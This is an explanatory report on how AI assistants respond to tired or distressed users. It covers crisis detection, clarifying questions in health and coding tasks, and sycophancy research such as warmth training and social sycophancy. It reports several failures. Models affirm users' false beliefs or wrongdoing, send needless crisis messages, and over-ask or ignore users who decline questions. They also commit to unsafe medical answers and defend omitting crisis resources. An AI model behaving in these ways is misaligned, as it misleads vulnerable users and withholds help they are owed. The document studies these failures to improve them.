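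The gaps don't seem to be mainly oversights. When researchers showed models one of their own replies next to one that met a criterion theirs had failed, the models usually preferred their own. Yet once told the criterion, they could tell which reply met it. When their own reply lacked resources, they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4 percent of their explanations. They may sometimes have been right, but the study can't settle that.

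Longer replies also tend to score higher on the test. The top-scoring model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting the scores for length moved it from first place to seventh. A long reply can include more of what a clinician might want, but a frightened, exhausted person may not get to a phone number in the eighth paragraph, so the number should come near the top.

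Other evaluations suggest that obvious crises are becoming less of a problem than subtle ones. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT reduced inadequate replies to distressed users by 65 to 80 percent, by the company's own measure. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* describes tests in which chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", hints of a serious condition spread across several messages. An assistant would make the same mistake if it answered the rope question without considering what the user said about the job and the rent ten minutes earlier.

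### Crisis messages to people who are only tired or sad

Every simulated user in *DistressBench* is in crisis, so the benchmark would not penalize a model that gave everyone a helpline number, including people who aren't in crisis. In real use, most crisis flags would be false. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector caught 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

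No study seems to have measured what an unneeded crisis message does to the person who gets it. A tired user may feel brushed off, or may start avoiding words that trigger the message, which would make them harder to help in a real crisis. People also stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Users of assistants may come to ignore helpline numbers in the same way, but this is a guess that researchers could test fairly easily.

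OpenAI also treats overreaction as a mistake in its examples. When a user says "I'm feeling a little lonely tonight", the approved reply offers to talk and asks what would help most, without mentioning a helpline. In another example, the assistant watches by video as someone walks away from a pan on a lit stove. OpenAI says the assistant should stay quiet until black smoke appears.

Suicidal thoughts may never become visible to other people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her parents had noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety but attributed them to her job search. Tiredness is therefore no evidence that someone is safe, though it is far too common to treat as a warning sign.

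When the signs are weak, a question is a better response than a crisis message because a wrong guess does the user little harm. For the worker who "cant think", the assistant should just write the email. If the worker had added that nobody would notice if they never came back, the assistant should write the email and ask about suicide. For the user resigning at 3 a.m., it can put one question under the draft letter: "Some people who write 'cant do this anymore' are thinking about suicide. Are you, or is it the job?" A user who only hates the job can ignore the question and still has the letter.

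## How often current assistants ask, and when they ask too much

Models in *DistressBench* often recognised a crisis but left out a recommended step towards help. Similarly, when the missing information is unrelated to safety, many models can tell that a request is ambiguous if asked to judge it, but they usually answer without asking for clarification when a user makes the same request.

### Ambiguous questions and direct answers

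*Knowing but Not Showing* tested how ten models handle ambiguity, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Most correctly identified roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. But even the models that asked most often, all Anthropic's Claude models, requested clarification in at most about 5 percent of their replies to those questions.

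The models may be worse at recognising ambiguity than this suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15 to 27 percent of the ambiguous questions. The researchers also asked the models to answer directly, which probably discouraged clarifying questions. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

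Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent, but made them ask clarifying questions even less often. The passages contain facts about the films but don't show which film the user means. An assistant that searches the web could make the same mistake with the fever dose if it found a reliable dosing page for a common strength of syrup and answered more confidently without finding out the strength of the parent's syrup.

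### Health questions with no sign of danger

Doctors use the term *premature closure* for committing to an answer before there is enough information to support it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) measured it in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. The main test used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, with marking criteria written by doctors.

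Doctors had tagged 181 of these questions as low-risk but lacking information needed for a good answer. GPT-5.4 answered 73 percent of them without asking for more information, DeepSeek R1 answered 96 percent, and the other models fell in between. Failure rates were much lower, from 5 to 36 percent, on 180 questions that lacked information and might be urgent.

These two sets of figures measure different mistakes. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the person to appropriate care. A reply that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would therefore pass without asking anything. The results show that models respond fairly well to signs of danger, but not that they ask more questions in urgent cases.

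The low-risk result matters most for users who don't sound alarmed. The parent at 4 a.m. mentions a fever but nothing that sounds like an emergency, and the widower writes calmly about his pension. An exhausted person may describe a worrying symptom as flatly as a trivial one. If a model is careful only when the wording suggests danger, it will answer these users without asking, and they may be less likely than rested users to notice what it assumed. Handler and colleagues did not compare tired or distressed users with others, so this is an inference from how the models handled the questions.

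Some of the direct answers may have been reasonable. A reply that stated its assumption but asked nothing could count as premature closure, even though it might suit an exhausted user better than a question. In one example, a user described recurring hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Asking about new medicines might have made the list much shorter.

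The instructions probably affected the results too. The standard prompt told the model to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which favours answering over asking. A second, safety-oriented prompt also told it to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked the information to give safe, specific advice. It didn't tell the model to ask for that information.

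The safety prompt reduced premature closure across the 861 questions by 4 to 8 percentage points. Grok 3 improved most, from 24.3 to 16.4 percent, or about 68 fewer failures. About 24 of those were on urgent questions. Even if the rest were all on low-risk questions, Grok 3 would still have answered about half of that group without asking.

Another 250 questions already contained enough information for a direct answer. Models asked for clarification or referred the user elsewhere in an average of 3.5 percent of these cases, with or without the safety prompt, so the prompt didn't make them cautious about everything. The low rate also suggests that these models could ask more about health without burdening many users needlessly, provided they pick the right questions to clarify.

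Handler and colleagues also removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions. The models could decline to choose, but they picked one of the wrong answers 53 to 82 percent of the time. The safety prompt reduced the average rate from about 70 to 48 percent, although Grok 3 became less accurate on questions that did have a correct answer.

In a harder test, doctors wrote 191 requests designed to draw out unsafe replies. One described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all 191 requests, models committed to an inappropriate answer in 59 to 91 percent of cases. Exhausted users aren't trying to trap a model, but they could easily propose a bad plan and ask for help carrying it out.

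GPT-5.4, the tested model with the lowest rate of premature closure, was also the main judge of the open-ended replies. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also tested, was a second judge. Their agreement was 0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference between the two groups of questions. Developers have since released newer versions of the models.

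Results on HealthBench as a whole seem similar. One of its seven themes is seeking context, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as noticing that key information is missing and asking for what would be most informative. In August 2025, the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) concluded that models were still unreliable at this, even though the best average scores on the benchmark had doubled within a year. On the 861 questions in the premature closure study, GPT-5.4 earned 60.9 percent of the available marks and DeepSeek R1 earned 43.8 percent, though those marks cover accuracy and completeness as well as asking.

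*MedPsy* (2026) reports HealthBench scores for two sizes of a medical model small enough to run on a user's own device. On the harder questions, context awareness was one of the two weakest of five skills for both sizes. This skill includes responding to clues in the conversation as well as asking for clarification, so the score is only a rough measure of asking.

### What people leave out about their own health

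Patients often don't know which facts are relevant, whereas a benchmark can give a model all of them. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real conversations in which users sometimes asked for treatment advice and only later supplied their medical history. In one pattern, users asked how to lower a lab result, then mentioned that a clinician had already called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

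In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), members of the public acted out medical scenarios and used a chatbot to decide what might be wrong and what to do. The models identified the conditions accurately when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. When people used the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to about the level of people without a chatbot. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, attribute the fall to users struggling to provide the necessary details. The participants were not ill and could reread their scenarios, whereas a sick person at home has to decide what to mention without a script.

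Sayres and colleagues, a team at Google, studied people with their own health questions. In interviews, participants valued questions that drew out details they wouldn't have thought to mention, even when these questions delayed the answer by several turns. The team then trained an assistant called Wayfinding AI to ask for context. In a randomised study, 130 people used both it and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash without knowing which was which. They preferred Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, relevance, tailoring and efficiency.

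The layout may have contributed to that preference. Wayfinding AI showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another, so users could see an answer before replying to anything. The ordinary assistant used a single column. Seeing an answer first would suit a tired user, but the study can't separate the benefit of the layout from that of the questions. It also measured what people liked, not whether the information was right, and it excluded questions about mental health.

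Patients in the middle of treatment ask a different kind of question, one that often depends on details the assistant doesn't have. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), 73 skin cancer patients with an average age of 72.5 practised dressing a mock wound while they waited for surgeons to close their own. They could ask a voice assistant questions, and a researcher secretly operated it. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 67 depended on something the assistant couldn't know from the instructions, usually what the patient was looking at.

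The researchers later gave the same questions to several language models, none of which could see the patient. When a patient asked "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said it appeared to be. The reference reply, written with a medical professional, said the Vaseline was in a labelled packet.

The reference replies included a clarifying question in only 4 of 171 cases. In 36 they described the object so that the patient could identify it, and in 5 they gave a test the patient could apply, such as whether the dressing covered the whole wound. A low rate of asking is therefore a fault only when the assistant treats missing facts as known. A description saves the patient a turn, but they have to look and judge for themselves, which some exhausted patients will find harder than reading out a label.

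More background information again had mixed effects. Seven models made at least one error in an average of 68 percent of replies when they had only the conversation, and in 55 percent when they also had the full procedure and a care leaflet. But after the researchers added the procedure, which listed the steps but didn't show which one the patient had reached, 35 replies newly jumped ahead before the patient had finished the current step, while only 7 stopped doing so.

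A further test included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models were told not to assume things they couldn't see, but they still made errors in an average of 47.5 percent of replies. That figure includes incorrect medical advice, so false assumptions account for only part of it.

### Longer conversations and coding agents

Most of these tests look at one reply. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations of two or three turns, in which simulated users answered an assistant's question precisely, vaguely, wrongly or not at all. At each turn, ten models had to choose between asking and answering. Their choices generally got worse as the conversation continued, mostly because they answered too soon. A small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell from 87 percent in the first turn to 21 percent in the third, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from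 89 to 80 percent.

An assistant can therefore start well but give up after one unhelpful reply. If the parent answers "the pink one" when asked how strong the syrup is, that doesn't give the strength, so the assistant should ask for the numbers on the label.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from programming, because researchers can run the code to see whether it works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from real software problems and gave them to six AI models acting as coding agents. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned asking. When required to question a simulated user who had the full description, they solved up to 74 percent more problems.

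Encouraging agents to ask had effects that varied widely between models. Under the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82 percent of the incomplete descriptions but only 3 percent of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93 percent of the complete descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A designer who writes "ask if anything is unclear" can't assume that the instruction will have the same effect on a new model.

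Having a separate component decide whether to ask can help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4 percent of incomplete problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent.

Newer models still misjudge when to ask. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the models were left to decide whether to ask, they often missed necessary questions. The paper's own method looks for many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. For all four agents, this method gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones.

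Unlike frightened parents, programmers reporting a fault usually have tests that will catch an assistant's bad guess. The coding results are most useful as evidence that a model that can solve a hard problem may still fail to ask about a missing detail.

### Asking too much

*Over-clarification* means asking questions whose answers would not change the response enough to justify the effort of answering them. It is easy to cause by accident. When Li and colleagues told a small Qwen2.5 model to ask questions before answering, it questioned every request, clear or ambiguous. Its answers about financial tables also became less accurate, scoring 0.177 instead of 0.312 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let the model choose whether to ask, it questioned about 41 percent of the clear requests and only 33 percent of the ambiguous ones.

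Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve results either. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had models question a simulated user before an agent tried to fix a software problem. The table shows the results for 250 problems with missing details.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
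| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full description provided | 0 | 41.6% |

The small trained model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. It focused more of its questions on what had gone wrong, such as the error message, which the researchers had found to be the most useful information. As the number of questions grew, the share that users could answer fell and success levelled off. Questions that users couldn't answer seemed to do harm as well as waste time. When the researchers removed the reward for asking answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions on average, but the agent solved only 24.4 percent of the problems, barely more than with no questions.

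Some widely used models tend to ask, while others tend to guess. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks with missing details and a tool for questioning a simulated user. Across three sets of tasks, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81 to 97 percent of attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0 to 50 percent. On one set, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions when it asked and completed 74 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.10 questions and completed 78 percent.

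A language model reviewed the questions and flagged over-clarification in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the other models. The most common fault overall was combining several questions into one, and that kind of question is also the most likely to overload someone who is stressed.

Pu and colleagues then changed what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Without asking any questions, it completed 39.3 percent of the steps in these tasks. The table shows how many questions it asked in 300 attempts and how much those questions helped.

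| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy, but available for questions | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Telling the agent that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions than telling it nothing, but gained only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions and lost 6.6 points. The agent evidently dropped some questions it needed to ask, but it was selective, asking much less often when it could infer the missing detail than when the task depended on that detail.

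"The user is exhausted" might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test that instruction. The comparison with a busy executive also understates the risk of guessing. The executive may have the energy to find a mistake later, or an assistant to find it, while the parent with the syringe may have neither. An instruction for exhausted users should therefore name the errors worth interrupting the user to prevent, such as a wrong dose or a message sent to the wrong person, rather than just tell the agent to ask less.

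Models can also keep asking questions after the user wants them to stop. In the *ClarifyMT-Bench* conversations, some simulated users declined to answer or told the assistant to get on with it. Seven of the ten models responded to these users by asking again more often than by answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again about 85 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63 percent of cases even when the user had given a precise, relevant answer. These results show that the same model can ask a vague user too few questions and a clear or unwilling user too many, although Luo and colleagues emphasise the first problem.

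An exhausted user who writes "idk just do it" is most like the users who declined. The assistant can write the sick-day email without asking more, but for the fever dose it should explain in a sentence why it needs the number on the bottle.

A related habit is the closing offer, as when an assistant finishes an email and adds, "Would you like me to make it more formal?" The user already has a usable email, so this isn't a clarifying question, and the benchmarks above don't measure it. One offer takes only a moment to read, but if every reply ends with one, users may learn to skip the last line, where an assistant is likely to put a clarifying question such as "Is it just today?" Some tired users may also feel they have to reply. Anthropic's one-question guideline for Claude would still allow a needless offer at the end of every reply.

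### How training discourages questions

Companies train assistants partly on human ratings of their replies. *Knowing but Not Showing* attributes the shortage of questions to these ratings, because models learn to produce whatever people rate as helpful. A rater who sees only one reply can easily prefer an answer over a clarifying question, since the answer looks complete and the rater may not know that it rests on a wrong guess about what the user meant. The question looks like a delay because the rater never sees the later turn where it helps.

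This is plausible, but the paper didn't change how raters judged replies to test it. Li and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained a model on example conversations that included clarifying questions. Its answers improved, but it never asked a question in the tests. It began to ask only after further training that rewarded useful questions and good timing. When they removed the reward for timing, it asked about far fewer ambiguous requests. So examples of good questions may not be enough if nothing rewards the model for asking them.

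Tests create a similar incentive. Most multiple-choice benchmarks assume that one option is correct, so a model gains nothing by saying that it needs to know more. Handler and colleagues suggest another cause for the results on health questions. Training may include many clear examples of emergencies, which teach a model to react to signs of danger, but fewer examples of recognising that a harmless-looking question can't yet be answered. Coding agents have a further reason to guess, since developers have largely optimised them to work without interruption. (Training for warmth is a separate influence, and bears more on whether a model agrees with a user than on whether it asks.)

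One remedy is to use simulated future turns to help decide which reply is better, as Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, do. A question can then be credited for the better answer it leads to. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the burden each question puts on the user. If the simulated user answers everything without objection, training does little to limit the model to questions that matter. However, practice with an impatient simulated user gave no clear advantage in the image-description study.

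Training can also reward questions that users can answer. The small model trained in *Asking What Matters* lost marks for repeating stock questions and for asking about something the user had already said, and gained marks for asking about information the user was likely to have. On one problem, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while the trained model asked none, which was better for the user.

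Luo and colleagues improved two small models without retraining them. Their system first estimates what kind of user it has, such as precise, vague or unwilling, and then decides whether to ask. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct decisions about unwilling users rose from 44 to 82 percent. An assistant could do the same with exhausted users. It can't reliably detect exhaustion, but it can detect that someone has ignored its last question or written "just pick". Either is often enough reason to stop asking, except where a wrong guess would be dangerous.

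## Sycophancy toward distressed users

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or pleasing a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An assistant can adapt to a tired user by asking fewer questions, but it is being sycophantic if it also stops telling them things they don't want to hear.

Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly than others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, count only replies that affirm a belief the user has stated, whether or not it is correct. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, include replies that do too much to protect the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The broader definition is needed for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check a reply against.

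### Feelings, beliefs and accommodation

An assistant can acknowledge a user's feeling without accepting the belief that comes with it. Telling a parent "I can see why you're frightened" acknowledges their fear, but adding "you're right, 10 ml is safe" also accepts their belief. An assistant can word a correction politely, and give a tired user less to read or answer, while still making the correction.

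One way to tell these apart from sycophancy is to ask whether the assistant would make the same factual claims if the user had hoped for the opposite answer. Skipping the question about tone in the sick-day email passes this test, but telling an exhausted parent that a dose looks right because the parent can't face another calculation does not.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues count emotional validation without criticism as one sign of sycophancy. They compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice, and found this kind of validation in 76 percent of the models' replies and 22 percent of people's. The researchers don't treat the human replies as correct, and some of the gap may come from people offering too little comfort.

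*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate scores, and an assistant can fail one without failing the other. The first measures whether the assistant's judgements follow the evidence. The second measures whether it acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B.

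They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models made more errors in all four:

- 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions
- 8.4 points more on common misconceptions
- 5.4 points more on conspiracy theories
- 4.9 points more on general knowledge

After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the researchers put the average increase at 7.43 percentage points. They also report an average relative increase of 60.3 percent. The relative figure is much larger because the original models' error rates were only 4 to 35 percent. A rise from 10 to 15 percent, for example, is 5 percentage points but a relative increase of 50 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than any of the four task averages and presumably describes particular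 models and conditions.

Some of these errors did not involve agreeing with the user. In a summary of the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that it doesn't, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

To test sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In relative terms, they were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief.

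The researchers also added remarks about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the assistant, or what was at stake. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals when the user stated no false belief.

| Remark added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 points |
| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 points |
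| Any relationship with the assistant | 6.55 points |
| Admiration for the assistant or deference to it | 5.24 points |

Sadness made the gap 60 percent wider. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the result doesn't apply to emotion in general. The study didn't test fear or exhaustion. The parent at 4 a.m. may resemble the users who mentioned high stakes more than the sad ones, and mentioning high stakes barely changed the gap.

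Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

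For the most important check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

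Telling a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model.

### Warmth or the training method

Warmth has benefits, such as the calming effect of supportive remarks in the video experiments with doctors. Giving up warmth would be a mistake if the models lost accuracy because of how the researchers trained them rather than because of warmth itself.

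*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the decline in accuracy after warmth training comes from the training data rather than the warm tone. The researchers rebuilt the Oxford training data at almost ten times the size and trained three small models on it. One version of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies, another from warm rewrites, and a third from rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original replies harmed performance about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. On questions about common misconceptions, both lowered a small Llama model's accuracy from 74 to 65 percent. The researchers attribute the decline to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

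This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn the Oxford result. The Oxford models mostly kept their mathematical ability, while one of Shi and colleagues' models fell from 82 to 55 percent in mathematics after training on ChatGPT's original replies. The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage. A general mismatch also doesn't explain why cold training left three larger models about as accurate as before. The original replies may also have been worse than the rewritten ones in ways unrelated to tone.

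A second experiment by Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. This time warm training left most scores nearly unchanged, which supports their argument. But all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure. Models trained to be warm mainly when someone needed emotional support did better on this test than those trained to be warm all the time. The training method clearly matters, but using the same warm tone for everything still seems to make models somewhat less honest.

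When Shi and colleagues surrounded test questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks, honesty scores rose in all six versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama model's medical score fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. That reply would fail a parent who needs to know a dose, even though it isn't flattery.

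*FIGS* shows that newer models can be both kind and accurate, but that instructions to be accurate can make them cold. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios designed to test for sycophancy. These rates don't show how often models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed.

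When GPT-6 Astra was told to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, but in separate scenarios testing whether it properly acknowledged what users shared, its failure rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in only 7.4 percent of scenarios, but its failure rate in the acknowledgment scenarios rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent.

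In a third set of instructions, the researchers asked the models for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. Sycophancy fell to 24.9 percent for Gemini and 8.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and none of the four models tested became colder. The researchers tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

### How sycophancy affects asking and assuming

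Sycophancy can make an assistant assume that the user's account is correct. In *Social Sycophancy*, models accepted the way users framed their problem in 90 percent of replies, compared with 60 percent for people. One user wanted to become more fearless on a longboard after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o assumed, without saying so, that the fear was the problem and offered ways to rebuild confidence, whereas a person replied that the fear was normal and useful.

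An assistant may also assume that the user wants comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writer of a message probably wanted. For requests for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers was "seeking validation".

The researchers then identified patterns in two Llama models' internal activity that went with such assumptions, and strengthened or weakened them while the models wrote. Strengthening the patterns for the user wanting support or being right made replies more validating and less direct. Strengthening those for the user wanting information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept the user's framing. The effects on factual questions were weak. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how assumptions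 about a user lead to sycophancy.

The assumption that users want comfort is sometimes right. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. In one group, 94 percent said the writer wanted reassurance or emotional support from another person, while 58 percent of a second group said they would expect it from an AI system. People evidently expect more information from AI, but the two questions were also worded differently, which may account for part of the gap.

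Sycophancy could also lead an assistant to avoid a question that might annoy or upset the user. When a parent may already have given a child too much medicine, the assistant needs to ask "How much have you given so far?", but the question can sound like blame. No study described here measured whether models avoid such questions. The Oxford study used complete questions with known answers, so it provides no evidence about clarification. Models ask too rarely, but raters' preference for immediate answers could explain that just as well.

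An assistant can also ask a soothing question instead of giving an unwelcome answer. It might ask the parent "How are you holding up?" when it should say that the dose was too high. This too is an inference. The closest evidence is from *Social Sycophancy*, which found that models used hedged or indirect language in 87 percent of replies, compared with 20 percent for people, but hedging isn't the same as asking. A kind question does no harm when the assistant also gives the answer. Asking it instead is avoidance when the assistant already knows what it needs to say and no reply from the user could change that.

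### What agreement does to people seeking advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the author's behaviour in 51 percent of cases. (The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate for these posts was zero.)

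In one of the study's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, the people it sided with were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make changes. Yet they rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings would therefore tend to reward it for siding with users, despite the harm.

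The researchers didn't include a neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. They also didn't recruit people in distress.

Another experiment varied tone separately from agreement. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This fits with the Oxford study, because warm wording may not harm the reader even if training a model to produce it makes the model agree more. It also suggests that making a sycophantic reply sound more clinical wouldn't protect the reader.

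Sycophancy seems less common in ordinary use than on posts chosen because the author was wrong. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where users sought personal guidance, according to an automatic classifier. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6 and links the drop to new training data, so developers can reduce the problem.

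### The farewell message

Suppose a user writes, "shes ignored me for 9 days which proves the friendship is over. write a goodbye msg, i cant keep crying about it". The assistant can take the hurt as given and should let the user decide whether to say goodbye. But it has good reason to doubt that nine days of silence proves the friendship is over, because the friend could also be ill, busy or ashamed of something.

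A sycophantic assistant might reply, "You deserve friends who show up for you", and draft a message beginning "Your silence has told me everything." This turns the user's guess into an accusation, which a distressed user may not notice. In the *Science* experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view.

A tired user may believe that a friend's silence means the friendship is over. Replying only "Silence doesn't prove that a friendship is over" is accurate but ignores the user's hurt and request. "I'm sure she's just busy" is kinder but has no more evidence behind it than the user's own explanation. Asking "What would feel most healing to say?" delays the unwelcome point and gives the user more work.

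A better reply would be: "It hurts to go nine days without hearing from a friend you care about, but you can't tell the reason from her silence alone. I'd send this first: 'I haven't heard from you and I miss you. Are we OK?' If you'd rather end the friendship now, you could send: 'I've decided to step back from our friendship. I wish you well.' Did anything happen between you before she went quiet?"

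The reply recommends the first message because the user can still say goodbye after sending it, whereas a goodbye is hard to take back. The question is worth asking because the answer could change this advice. If the friend had ended an argument by saying "never contact me again", the user would probably be right about the friendship, and the assistant should withdraw its suggestion to get in touch.

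A request for a goodbye message can also be a warning sign of suicide. Here the friend's silence explains the request, and crying over a lost friendship is common. If the user wanted the message to say "none of this was your fault" or wanted to write to several people, the assistant should ask directly about suicide before drafting it.

The user might instead reply, "no its over, just agree with me." This adds pressure but no evidence. In *FIGS*, giving in to pressure was the most common sycophantic failure, and it occurred in an average of 33 percent of the relevant scenarios under ordinary instructions. The assistant should still say it can't tell why the friend is quiet. But people don't have to prove anything to end a friendship, so the assistant shouldn't keep arguing or make the user try the other message first. The goodbye it has already drafted doesn't mention the friend's motives,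 so the user can send it without accusing her of anything.
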